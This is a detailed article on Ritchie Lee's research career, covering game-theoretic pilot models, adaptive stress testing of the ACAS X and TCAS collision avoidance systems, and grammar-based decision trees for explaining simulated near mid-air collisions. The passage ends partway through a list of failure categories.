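# Ritchie Lee: career and research on finding failures in safety-critical systems

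## Education, employers and early research, to 2014

Ritchie Lee is known for research on finding failures in safety-critical systems, which are machines and software whose faults can kill people, such as the equipment that keeps aircraft from colliding. He developed adaptive stress testing (AST), which searches a computer simulation for the most likely way a system can fail. He was at NASA's Ames Research Center in California when the journal article on AST came out in December 2020.

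AST is designed for mature safety systems, which hardly ever fail, even in simulation. Engineers commonly test such a system by simulating it many times under randomly drawn conditions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) pointed out that random sampling does not steer the simulation toward a failure, so one may take a very large number of runs to appear. If a failure occurs in one simulated encounter in a million, a tester would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and might then have only two or three examples to learn from. Mathematical proof can rule a failure out altogether, but it scales badly, and engineers who use it often have to work with a simplified model or one part of the system.

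In Lee's work, safety validation means checking whether a system can fail in the conditions in which it will operate, how it would fail, and how likely that is. The probability matters because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any self-driving car to avoid a crash. The system under test is the software or machine whose failures the tester seeks. It runs in a simulator with a model of its surroundings. A black-box simulator is one that the tester can run and observe without access to its inner workings. A disturbance is anything random in the surroundings that the search may choose, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pilot's manoeuvre. Reinforcement learning finds by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. In adaptive stress testing (AST), the actions are disturbances, and the reward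 favours those that lead to a failure through a likely sequence of events.

### Employers and collaborators

Lee's earliest documented affiliation is Carnegie Mellon University Silicon Valley, in the NASA Ames Research Park at Moffett Field. He listed it in March 2011 in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011), which presented a model of how pilots react to collision warnings, and again in two 2012 papers. The affiliation alone does not show whether he was on the staff or a student.

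NASA's record of the 2015 paper on AST, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, lists Lee's affiliation as SGT, Inc., a contractor also at Moffett Field. Two later papers give his address as Carnegie Mellon again: *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017), on explaining failures with decision trees, and *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), on comparing two collision avoidance systems. It is unclear from these addresses whether Lee held the two positions at once or went from one to the other and back.

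By 2020 he was at NASA Ames, the affiliation given in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), published in November, and in a journal article by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), published in December. The latest dated evidence of his position is from July 2021, when NASA added the journal article to its technical-report catalogue, again with Lee at Ames. His name is also on a paper about small drones, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, which the publication index Rankless' *Ritchie Lee* dates to 2022. An undated web page of a software group at Ames, NASA's *Robust Software Engineering*, lists the AST software among the group's tools but does not list Lee among its members. He may have left NASA or moved to another group there, or the page may just omit him.

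No comparable source documents his degrees. The bibliography *Ritchie Lee* on csauthors.net lists 17 papers from 2011 to 2021 and no doctoral thesis, but it also omits the 2015 AST paper, so it may be missing a thesis too. His documented link with Stanford University is through papers he coauthored with Mykel Kochenderfer, not through a degree.

Lee and Kochenderfer worked together before their papers listed Kochenderfer at Stanford. Lee and Wolpert thanked him for feedback in 2011, and when he and Lee first published together in 2012, he was at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that worked on aircraft collision avoidance for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, he is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford and does his research at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory.

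Ole Mengshoel, a co-author of the main AST papers, was at Carnegie Mellon Silicon Valley and later at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. Michael Owen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory co-wrote the 2015 paper and the 2020 article. Guillaume Brat, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, belongs to the Robust Software Engineering group at NASA Ames, though NASA's record of that paper lists him at Carnegie Mellon. David Wolpert, Lee's main collaborator in his early work on game theory, was at NASA Ames in 2011 and at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute by mid-2012.

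### Two pilots on a collision course

The 2011 paper was about the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft must carry. When TCAS detects a threat, it issues an advisory to climb, descend or level off. Its designers assumed that the pilot would wait five seconds and then carry out the manoeuvre precisely, accelerating at a quarter of g. Lee and Wolpert cited a study of the Boston area in which pilots met these assumptions in only 13% of cases. In 64% they moved the right way, but too slowly or too gently. In the other 23% they went in the opposite direction, some perhaps because they were flying by sight under rules that permit it.

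Lee and Wolpert thought a pilot who looks out of the window, sees no danger and ignores the alarm may be acting sensibly rather than just disobeying, given how often the alarm is false. On this view, the harm comes from how false alarms combine with what pilots want, and not necessarily from the high rate of false alarms in itself. A designer who can predict the combined effect can design around it.

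Their model joined a Bayes net, which is a diagram of random quantities and the probabilities that link them, with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. Sensors, software and aircraft motion received fixed probabilities. Each pilot instead received a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the pilot likes them:

$$U = k_1 \log(d + \varepsilon) - k_2\,|v - v_0| - k_3\,|v - v_T|$$

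Here $d$ is the smallest distance between the two aircraft during the encounter, $v$ is the vertical speed the pilot chooses, $v_0$ is the aircraft's present vertical speed, $v_T$ is the vertical speed TCAS recommends, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are weights. The first term rewards separation, and its logarithm penalises a given loss of distance far more when the aircraft are already close. The second term penalises changing the present vertical speed, and the third departing from the advisory. Interviews with pilots suggested this order of importance, so $k_1$ is the largest weight and $k_3$ the smallest.

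Each pilot's best move depends on what the other will do, which can lead to an endless regress (A thinks that B thinks that A thinks...). Lee and Wolpert cut this off with level-K reasoning, an idea from experimental game theory. A level-0 pilot ignores the other and picks a vertical speed at random from a wide bell curve centred on the advisory. A level-1 pilot assumes that the other is at level 0, and a level-2 pilot assumes level 1. In the simulations every pilot reasoned at level 2, and so wrongly assumed that the other was at level 1. In experiments, people typically reason at a level between 1 and 2. Lee and Wolpert claimed only that the procedure predicts aggregate behaviour well, not that pilots consciously think this way.

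The model reaches a choice in four steps:

1. The pilot draws five candidate vertical speeds at random, anywhere from a descent of 50 feet per second to a climb of 50.
2. The pilot imagines ten versions of the situation that fit the advisory and the view from the cockpit, each including a move by the other pilot, who reasons one level lower.
3. For each candidate, the model runs the imagined encounters forward and averages the pilot's utility, giving more weight to the likelier versions.
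4. The pilot flies the candidate with the highest average.

The two sample sizes represent the limits of human thought. A pilot with infinitely many candidates and imagined situations would be perfectly rational, while a pilot with a single candidate would choose at random. Low levels of reasoning also keep the computation manageable, since the amount required grows roughly as the number of pilots raised to the power $K$.

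Lee and Wolpert then varied the settings and averaged the results of 1,800 simulated encounters for each one. They scored each encounter by the smallest distance between the aircraft, or as zero if it ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), with the aircraft closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Making the pilots' own view less accurate reduced separation faster than making the TCAS sensors less accurate, which would matter when deciding whether to pay for better sensors or better cockpit displays. They also tried adding advisories to turn, which TCAS does not give. A program simulated the rest of the encounter for each of five possible turns by the second aircraft and recommended the best. This increased separation across the whole range of outcomes, compared with advising both aircraft to hold their heading.

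These results illustrate a technique and are not findings about air traffic. Lee and Wolpert set the utility weights and sample sizes by hand, used a simplified TCAS, let each pilot move only once and discarded encounters in which TCAS would have revised its advice. In the test of turning advisories, they used the same pilot model to select the turns and to evaluate them. They cautioned that the parameters were uncalibrated and recommended a follow-up with experimental data.

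### Decisions over time, and data from cheap experiments

Two papers from 2012 addressed weaknesses of the pilot model. One weakness was that the model covered only a single move, while real encounters involve a series of decisions. Writing out every decision separately makes the calculation too slow after a few time steps. In *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012) avoided this by having each player start by choosing a policy, a fixed rule that turns what the player remembers into an action. To find a level-2 player's policy, they held the other players to their level-1 policies and used reinforcement learning to find the best reply. Because the other players' behaviour is fixed, they become part of the environment, and the game becomes a series of ordinary learning problems with one learner each.

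The test case was a cyber attack on an electric power grid. The defender, who operates the grid, sees its full state, while the attacker sees only the part already compromised. Lee and colleagues wanted to predict how real people would play, so they allowed for players with limited or noisy memories. Most uses of reinforcement learning in games aim instead for the strongest possible play.

The other weakness was the lack of data. Experiments with trained pilots in realistic simulators are expensive and yield few observations, while those with less trained people on simple equipment yield many observations of doubtful relevance. In *Predicting the behavior of interacting humans by fusing data from multiple sources*, Schlicht, Lee and colleagues (2012) asked whether combining both kinds of data could predict what the trained pilots would do. Two simulated pilots approached each other and each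 chose one change of heading. The utility function now had only one unknown, a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A pilot gained $w$ times the final distance between the aircraft and lost $(1-w)$ times the size of the turn. In the cheaper experiment, the pilots had no instrument panel and relied on the view out of the window.

Schlicht and colleagues compared two ways of using the data. The first predicted pilots' turns from those in similar encounters, without modeling how pilots decide. The second assumed the level-K model, estimated $w$ from the observed turns and then simulated new encounters. It predicted better overall. Adding data from novices helped it when there were 1,000 novice examples and when novices weighed safety against staying on course much as experts did. When the experts' weights were 0.89 and 0.90, data from novices with weights of 0.88 and 0.89 helped, but data from novices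 with weights of 0.80 and 0.81 did not.

The experiment's design favoured the level-K methods. All the pilots were simulated, and they made decisions using the same model that those methods assumed. One method, which averaged over many possible weights instead of settling on one, also started from a prior guess centred on the true values. The methods would have neither advantage with real pilots, so the comparison shows only that the approach works when its assumptions hold.

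Lee's other papers from 2011 to 2013, as listed in *Ritchie Lee*, include one on estimating the output of partly shaded solar panels with a neural network, one on attacks that flood a computer network with traffic, and a journal article on the security of control systems. *An Integrated Safety and Systems Engineering Methodology for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, from a 2012 aerospace conference, is the closest to his later subject. Its title describes a method that makes safety analysis part of the general engineering of a drone. He returned to the safety of small drones in the 2022 paper.

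The influence of this early work on AST has to be inferred from the papers' contents. AST research kept the setting of simulated encounters between two aircraft, with an NMAC as the event to avoid. It also kept the distance of closest approach, but reversed its sign. Lee and Wolpert's pilots gained utility by keeping this distance large, whereas in the standard AST reward, as given in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, a run that ends without a failure scores worse the wider the miss. The power-grid paper had already used reinforcement learning to find the best sequence of actions against opponents whose behaviour was fixed, and AST does much the same with the system under test in the opponent's place. The general method does not use level-K reasoning. The formulation by Lee and colleagues needs only a probability for each disturbance, not a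 model of what one pilot believes about another.

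## Adaptive stress testing and the ACAS X aircraft tests, 2015 to 2020

Lee, Kochenderfer, Mengshoel, Brat and Owen introduced adaptive stress testing (AST) in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a paper for an avionics conference in Prague in September 2015. They tried the method on a prototype of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace TCAS. In 2018, Lee and a larger group of co-authors added a way to compare two systems. The 2020 journal article described both methods and gave fuller results.

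The tests were part of the ACAS X development programme. Lee and colleagues belonged to the validation team, received prototypes from the FAA and reported the failures they found to the developers. The testers were not entirely independent of the designers. A column from the International Federation of Airworthiness traces ACAS X to research that Kochenderfer and others began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the early 2010s.

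### Why ACAS X was hard to test

TCAS and ACAS X give the same kinds of vertical advisory, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. If both aircraft carry a system, the systems exchange messages so that they do not send both aircraft up or both down.

TCAS and ACAS X choose advisories differently. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, TCAS interrogates the other aircraft's transponder once a second and applies fixed rules to decide whether there is a hazard, which way the pilot should go and how fast. ACAS X uses databases stored on the aircraft to estimate a penalty for each possible action, and selects the action with the lowest penalty. It also allows for the chance that the other aircraft will change altitude at any moment. The FAA wanted fewer unnecessary alarms as traffic grew, without more collisions.

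Researchers had tried to prove properties of ACAS X mathematically. Some used model checking, in which a program checks every state and path of a model. Others used theorem proving on idealised equations of motion. Lee and colleagues explained in 2018 that the full system was too large for either method, so the studies concentrated on core components of ACAS X and generally used simplified models of the aircraft and pilots.

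Random simulation could run the actual software, but the number of possible encounters grows exponentially with the number of time steps, and a failure found by chance is not necessarily a likely one.

### Turning the most likely failure into a score

In the ACAS X tests, AST started from fixed aircraft positions, speeds and headings and moved forward one second at a time. The disturbances were the pilots' own changes of airspeed, vertical speed and heading. A statistical model of US airspace, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from radar records, supplied the probability of each change. Once a pilot began to follow an advisory, that pilot's changes of vertical speed were no longer random.

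The goal is to find the sequence of disturbances with the highest probability among all those that end in failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, $T$ is the time the run ends, and $E$ is the set of failure states, in this case NMACs. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence because disturbances at different times are independent in the model.

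Reinforcement learning needs a reward to add up, so Lee and colleagues replaced the product and the condition with a reward in three parts:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed reward that is zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Without $d$, the rewards for runs that avoid a failure would differ only by the runs' likelihood. Because $d$ is included, the search favors an encounter in which the aircraft came within 600 feet over an equally likely one in which they stayed a mile apart.

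The logarithm converts multiplication into addition. Suppose that a run has two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.001. Their natural logarithms are about −2.3 and −4.6, which add up to −6.9, the logarithm of 0.001. Since the logarithm always rises as its argument rises, the failure with the highest sum is also the one with the highest product. (The 2020 article credits this step to the logarithm's convexity, but the logarithm is concave, and what matters is that it is increasing.)

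One of the NMACs in the article has a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which gives a log-likelihood of about −39.8 and a total score of $R_E - 39.8$. If the simulator measures distance in feet, a run in which the aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart loses 1,000 points for the miss. That run would score far below the failure even if its disturbances had a log-likelihood of zero. A very unlikely failure therefore outscores a wide miss, and likelihood serves mainly to rank failures against each other. With a miss of just over 100 feet, the gap would be only about 60 points plus $R_E$, so the event reward $R_E$ has to be large enough to keep unlikely failures ahead of close misses.

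The value $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ is a probability density, not the probability that the encounter will happen. Speeds and turn rates vary continuously, so any exact sequence has a probability of zero. The density also depends on the units and on how many quantities vary. Researchers can use it to rank similar encounters under the same model, but not to estimate how often one will occur.

### Using random seeds to revisit a situation

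A search that explores different ways an encounter could unfold has to return to earlier points and try alternatives. This was difficult with ACAS X because the FAA supplied it as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. The testers could restart the program and step it forward, but they could not save its state partway through an encounter and restore it later.

Lee and colleagues solved this with the simulator's random number generator. The generator uses a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same results. If every random event in the simulator depends on this generator, the seed determines the disturbance. At each step, the search supplies a seed. The simulator uses it to draw a disturbance, advances by one second, and returns the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

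The list of seeds used so far can then stand in for the hidden state. To return to the twelfth second of an earlier run, the program restarts the simulator and feeds in the same first twelve seeds. Engineers can replay a failure the same way.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) decides which seeds to try. Each run goes as follows:

1. The program starts at the root of a tree of previous runs. At each point it either follows a seed that it has already tried there or draws a new one.
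2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. It completes the run with randomly drawn seeds.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the estimated value of each seed it followed through the tree.

When it chooses among seeds it has already tried, it takes the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

Here, $s$ is the list of seeds so far and $x$ is the candidate seed. $Q$ is the average total reward that followed $x$, $N(s)$ is the number of times the program has reached $s$, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times it has tried $x$ there. The second term is larger for seeds the program has tried less often, and $c$, set to 100 in the ACAS X tests, controls the term's weight.

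There are so many possible seeds that the program could draw a new one at every visit and never determine which are good. Another rule therefore limits the number of seeds at each point to roughly $0.5N(s)^{0.85}$, or about 25 after 100 visits. The program also separately records the best run so far, because the tree does not store the randomly completed part of a run, where a failure may occur.

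### Encounters between two and three aircraft

In the first test in the 2020 article, Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft starting points from the airspace model and ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 seconds from each. They found an NMAC from 18 of the starting points. For the other 82, they could not tell whether the search had missed a failure or none was possible.

They sorted the failures by hand, though Lee later worked on grouping them automatically. Several came from bad timing. In the encounter with a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, ACAS X advised the first pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot's delay in responding left too little time to avoid the NMAC, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

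Other failures involved unusually sharp turns, pilots who first manoeuvred hard against the advisory, or an aircraft in level flight that suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. The last kind is probably even rarer in reality than in the model, because real pilots receive a traffic alert before any advisory and the simulator left out the alert's effect. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier in such cases, but it would then have raised more alarms in ordinary flight.

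In the three-aircraft tests, the team spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them at its centre, so that without intervention they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starting points and found 25 near mid-air collisions. Some occurred simply because an aircraft had to avoid one neighbour above it and another below.

Other encounters exposed a flaw in the coordination messages, which aircraft exchange in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they climb or descend around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and all three systems advised the same vertical speed. The aircraft closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

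The ACAS X and TCAS developers were already working on this problem. The result is still good evidence that AST is effective, because the search found a real design flaw without any information about how the coordination worked.

Lee and colleagues also compared MCTS with plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every disturbance at random. They ran both methods on the same laptop for equal computing time, using 100 two-aircraft encounters and time limits of up to about 40 minutes. MCTS found more NMACs as the limit rose, while plain simulation found none at any limit. The average score of the best runs was roughly between −1,400 and −2,200, which shows how heavily misses weighed in the totals. The experiment did not include importance sampling or the cross-entropy method, two established ways to make rare events more frequent in simulation, so it does not show that AST outperforms them.

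### Looking for failures in only one system

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS also needs to know whether the new system fails anywhere the old one would have coped. One could find ACAS X failures with AST and replay each with TCAS, but the search would then ignore TCAS until the end. Differential adaptive stress testing (DAST) instead runs two simulators side by side, one with the system under test and one with the baseline, and gives both the same seeds. For a complete run, its score is

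$$G = F_1 - F_2 + \sum_t \left(\log p_t^{(1)} + \log p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

where $F_1$ applies to the system under test and $F_2$ to the baseline. Each $F$ equals $R_E$ if that system's run ends in an NMAC and minus the miss distance if it does not. The sum covers the likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulators. If both systems fail, the two event rewards cancel out. If only the system under test fails, the score is $R_E$ plus the baseline's miss distance, before the likelihoods. The search therefore looks for encounters that the baseline resolves with plenty of room.

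The same seed produces the same disturbances as long as the two systems behave alike. Once their advisories differ, the aircraft are in different situations, and the seed may produce different pilot behaviour in each simulator. Some of the difference in outcome could then come from the pilots' flying rather than the advisories.

In 2018 Lee and colleagues added a penalty for simulated pilots who accelerated hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew of those failures and wanted to see others. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft starting points with 3,000 simulations each. Each search took three hours on one processor, for a total of about 8,100 processor-hours. They kept the ten best runs from each starting point. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision when the aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS, and those 28 came from only 10 starting points.

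Many of these failures involved late alerts. ACAS X avoids unnecessary alarms partly by waiting longer, which can be dangerous when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. In one case, both aircraft were moving vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told the pilots to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could comply, and a stronger advisory in the same direction then brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

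In the 2020 article, Lee and colleagues added the reverse search, for cases where TCAS fails and ACAS X does not. They found 39 failures from 22 starting points. In several, TCAS reversed its advice. In one, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. The pilots responded late, each time just after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, so each response brought them closer together. They crossed three times before the NMAC. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not change it. Lee and colleagues thought this might be because ACAS X has a better method of estimating the other aircraft's vertical speed.

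### What the counts can and cannot show

The search found 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues called this reassuring because it agreed with earlier random simulations. The number of starting points that led to failures is a better guide than the number of failures, since up to ten failures could come from the same starting point and be very similar. The difference was larger by that measure, with 22 starting points for TCAS and 10 for ACAS X, though both numbers are small.

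The search deliberately steered each encounter towards a failure, so these counts do not measure how often collisions would occur. The evidence that ACAS X lowers the overall risk comes from FAA figures in the 2020 article. In almost six million simulated encounters from the same airspace model, the probability of an NMAC was about 1.7 in 10,000 with a later version of ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS. AST found a failure from 18% of its starting points, which is about a thousand times the FAA's figure for ACAS X.

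The simulator was also simpler than real flight. Its sensors had no noise, and every pilot followed advisories perfectly, responding five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. Lee and Wolpert had challenged this kind of assumption in 2011. According to more recent FAA figures, reported by The Air Current, 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend. The AST experiments could not find failures that depend on a pilot ignoring an advisory or on a faulty sensor reading. Stroeve (2025), in *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems*, found that validation studies of collision avoidance more broadly had considered sensor errors and variation among pilots only to a limited extent.

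### Certification and deployment

RTCA, a US organisation that develops standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Lee and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to the certification case of ACAS X", but did not say how much. They had tested development versions, not the final one, and the case also relied on tens of millions of ordinary simulated encounters.

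In 2020 the FAA approved a technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft that Lee's team had tested, and for ACAS Xo, which handles special operations such as approaches to parallel runways. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* extended international aviation standards to both from 3 November 2022. In 2022 the FAA stopped taking applications to certify new TCAS designs.

Airlines have been much slower to get the equipment. Around March 2026, The Air Current reported that the FAA had not yet certified any commercial ACAS X product for aeroplanes. Its account of the certification is more specific than the International Federation of Airworthiness column, which describes ACAS X as having already arrived in US airspace.

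Interest in ACAS X grew after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., in January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on all aircraft that now carry TCAS. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before impact. ACAS Xa on the airliner would have made less difference. FlightGlobal reported from the board's hearing that both ACAS Xa and TCAS suppress advisories to climb or descend at low altitude, so neither would have issued one to the airliner's pilots.

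ACAS X also needs ADS-B In, a receiver for the position signals that other aircraft broadcast, and many airliners lack one. On 17 November 2026, two senators announced that Congress had agreed to require the receivers on airliners and other civilian aircraft (Funk, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). The rules for military aircraft were still in dispute. By 7 December, the Senate Commerce Committee had announced a final agreement between the House and Senate committees responsible for transport and the armed services (*Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Requiring the receivers would remove one obstacle to ACAS X but would not by itself oblige airlines to install the system.

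## Explaining failures with decision trees, 2017 to 2018

Engineers who run a search like AST end up with a large set of failures and still have to work out what the failures have in common. Stress testing of one ACAS X prototype gave Lee's team 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, 863 of which ended in an NMAC. For each encounter, the simulator logged 77 quantities once a second for 50 seconds, or 3,850 values. The quantities included numbers, such as altitude, as well as categories and yes-or-no signals, such as whether an alarm was sounding.

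Experts normally sorted such encounters by hand. In a 2017 manuscript, Lee and colleagues argued that this would become too slow and expensive as datasets grew. They proposed the grammar-based decision tree (GBDT), which groups the encounters automatically and describes each group in terms an engineer can understand. Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon, developed it with Kochenderfer, Mengshoel and Joshua Silbermann of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The final version appeared at a data-mining conference in May 2018.

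A decision tree sorts records with a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. In an ordinary tree, each question compares one value with a threshold, which works poorly for events that unfold over time. For example, "Was the pilot responding at second 20?" can have different answers for two encounters that are identical except that one starts a few seconds later. A GBDT can instead use the question of whether the pilot responded at any point.

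### How a grammar produces rules

A grammar is a list of permitted substitutions. The program begins with a start symbol and keeps replacing placeholders until none remain. In the small grammar that Lee and colleagues used as an illustration, every rule begins with $F$ ("eventually") or $G$ ("globally"). The placeholder inside the brackets can become a yes-or-no signal, a comparison such as "vertical rate is less than 5", or two of these joined by "and". Leaving out some intermediate steps, one rule develops like this:

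$$\text{Start} \to F(\text{signal}) \to F(\text{signal} \land \text{signal}) \to F(x_1 \land x_2)$$

Here $x_1$ means that an advisory is active and $x_2$ means that the pilot is responding. $F$ is true if the condition in brackets holds at one or more time steps, while $G$ is true only if it holds at all of them. Each operator reduces a time series to a single true or false value. A simple dictionary of phrases translates the finished rule into English as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding."

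The record below is invented to show the rule at work.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory active ($x_1$) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pilot responding ($x_2$) | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Both | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Vertical rate, feet per second ($x_3$) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

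Both signals are on at second 8, so $F(x_1 \land x_2)$ is true. $G(x_1 \land x_2)$ would be false. If the advisory and the response both came four seconds later in a longer record, neither result would change.

In the example tree, a record that satisfies this rule is next tested against $G(x_3 < 5)$, which means that the vertical rate is always below 5. The invented record fails this test because its vertical rate is 6 at second 8. It therefore joins the group of records in which the pilot responded to an active advisory and the vertical rate reached 5 or more at some point. The rules along the path to each endpoint of the tree, or leaf, describe the records in that group. The groups cannot overlap, since each record follows only one path.

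Engineers also use the grammar to encode what they know about the subject. For ACAS X, Lee and colleagues allowed rules to compare a heading only with angles from −180 to 180 degrees, and a vertical rate only with values from −80 to 80 feet per second. Rules could also use the difference between two quantities, compare their signs, or count how many seconds a condition held.

### Choosing between accurate rules and short ones

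The program builds the tree from the top. It starts with all the records together, searches the grammar for a good rule, splits the records by that rule and does the same with each half. It stops splitting a group when all its records have the same label, here NMAC or no NMAC, or when the tree reaches a set depth. The best rule $e$ is the one with the lowest value of

$$f(e) = w_1 I_G(e) + w_2 N_e$$

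$I_G$ is the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the labels are in the two groups that the rule creates. $N_e$ is the number of nodes in the diagram of substitutions that produced the rule, so it grows with the rule's complexity. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the importance of $I_G$ and $N_e$.

With two labels, a group in which a share $p$ of the records are NMACs has an impurity of $2p(1-p)$. This is 0 if all the records have the same label and 0.5 if they are split evenly between the two labels. $I_G$ is the sum of the two groups' impurities.

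Suppose there are ten encounters, five of them NMACs. A simple rule with 4 nodes puts four NMACs and one safe encounter in one group, and one NMAC and four safe encounters in the other. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, for a total of 0.64. A complicated rule with 10 nodes separates the labels perfectly and has an impurity of 0. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.05$, the simple rule scores 0.84 and the complicated one 0.5, so the program picks the complicated rule. If $w_2$ rises to 0.2, the scores become 1.44 and 2.0, and the program picks the simple rule.

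Standard decision trees weight each group's impurity by its size, but the formula in the 2017 manuscript does not. A tiny pure group therefore counts as much as a large one. This may be one reason one category in the ACAS X results had only two encounters.

A grammar can generate far too many rules to try them all. The 2018 paper compared three ways of searching:

- Monte Carlo search makes every substitution at random and keeps the best rule it happens to produce.
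- Grammatical evolution writes the choice of substitutions as a string of ones and zeros, then combines and mutates the best strings over many generations.
- Genetic programming does the same with the rules' tree diagrams, exchanging compatible branches and replacing others with random ones.

The 2017 manuscript also tests Monte Carlo tree search, the method AST used to find failures. This search produced slightly shorter rules than genetic programming but was slightly less accurate.

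### Tests on sign language and aircraft encounters

Lee and colleagues first tried GBDTs on a public dataset of Australian Sign Language, recorded from people wearing instrumented gloves. They used 216 recordings, 27 for each of eight words, with 22 measurements of the hands over time. They then tried GBDTs on the 10,000 aircraft encounters. They ran 20 trials per method, each time training on a random 70% of the data and testing on the other 30%, with the same mix of labels in both parts.

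Lee and colleagues cut off each aircraft record five seconds before the aircraft were closest. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is defined by the distance between aircraft, so the best rule from the full records would have restated that definition.

They compared GBDTs with an ordinary decision tree, a random forest (many trees that vote) and Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier.

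| Method | Sign language: accuracy | Encounters: accuracy | Encounters: share of NMACs identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDT, genetic programming | 98.7% | 95.9% | 84% |
| GBDT, Monte Carlo search | 98.4% | 95.8% | 85% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 75.9% | 93.8% | 65% |
| Random forest | 98.4% | 92.5% | 16% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 68.6% | 87.1% | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, where recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a method identifies. The two sets of figures are consistent only if the published recall is an average over NMACs and safe encounters. The column matters because accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare. A program that always answered "no NMAC" would be right 91.4% of the time.

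On sign language, the random forest did as well as the GBDT, with a difference of less than one recording in tests of about 65 recordings each. The GBDT's advantage is that people can read its rules, which averaged 3.6 symbols on this data. For comparison, $F(x_1 \land x_2)$ has four. The GBDT separated "same" and "different" from the other words by a fully bent left little finger, then separated the two by whether the right palm ever faced upwards. Lee and colleagues watched videos of the signs to check that such rules made sense.

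On the aircraft encounters, the GBDT was clearly better than the other methods, though its rules were longer, averaging 5.4 symbols. Lee and colleagues said the random forest failed because it picks quantities at random and only a few of the 77 were useful. The comparison somewhat favoured the GBDT, because its grammar had built-in operations for comparing the two aircraft, while the other methods received the raw values and were not designed for time series. Random search did almost as well as genetic programming, which suggests that the grammar mattered more than the search method.

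### Six kinds of near collision

The tree for the aircraft data had 16 leaves, and six of them were NMAC categories. Its first rule asked whether the vertical speeds that the two pilots were aiming for ever differed by 50 feet per second or more. In four categories they did:

- **Category 1:** An aircraft climbing below another suddenly climbed much faster, about five seconds before the NMAC.
- **Category 2:** The aircraft stayed well apart until both manoeuvred sharply towards each other near the end, with one pilot departing from the advisory by at least 30 feet per second.
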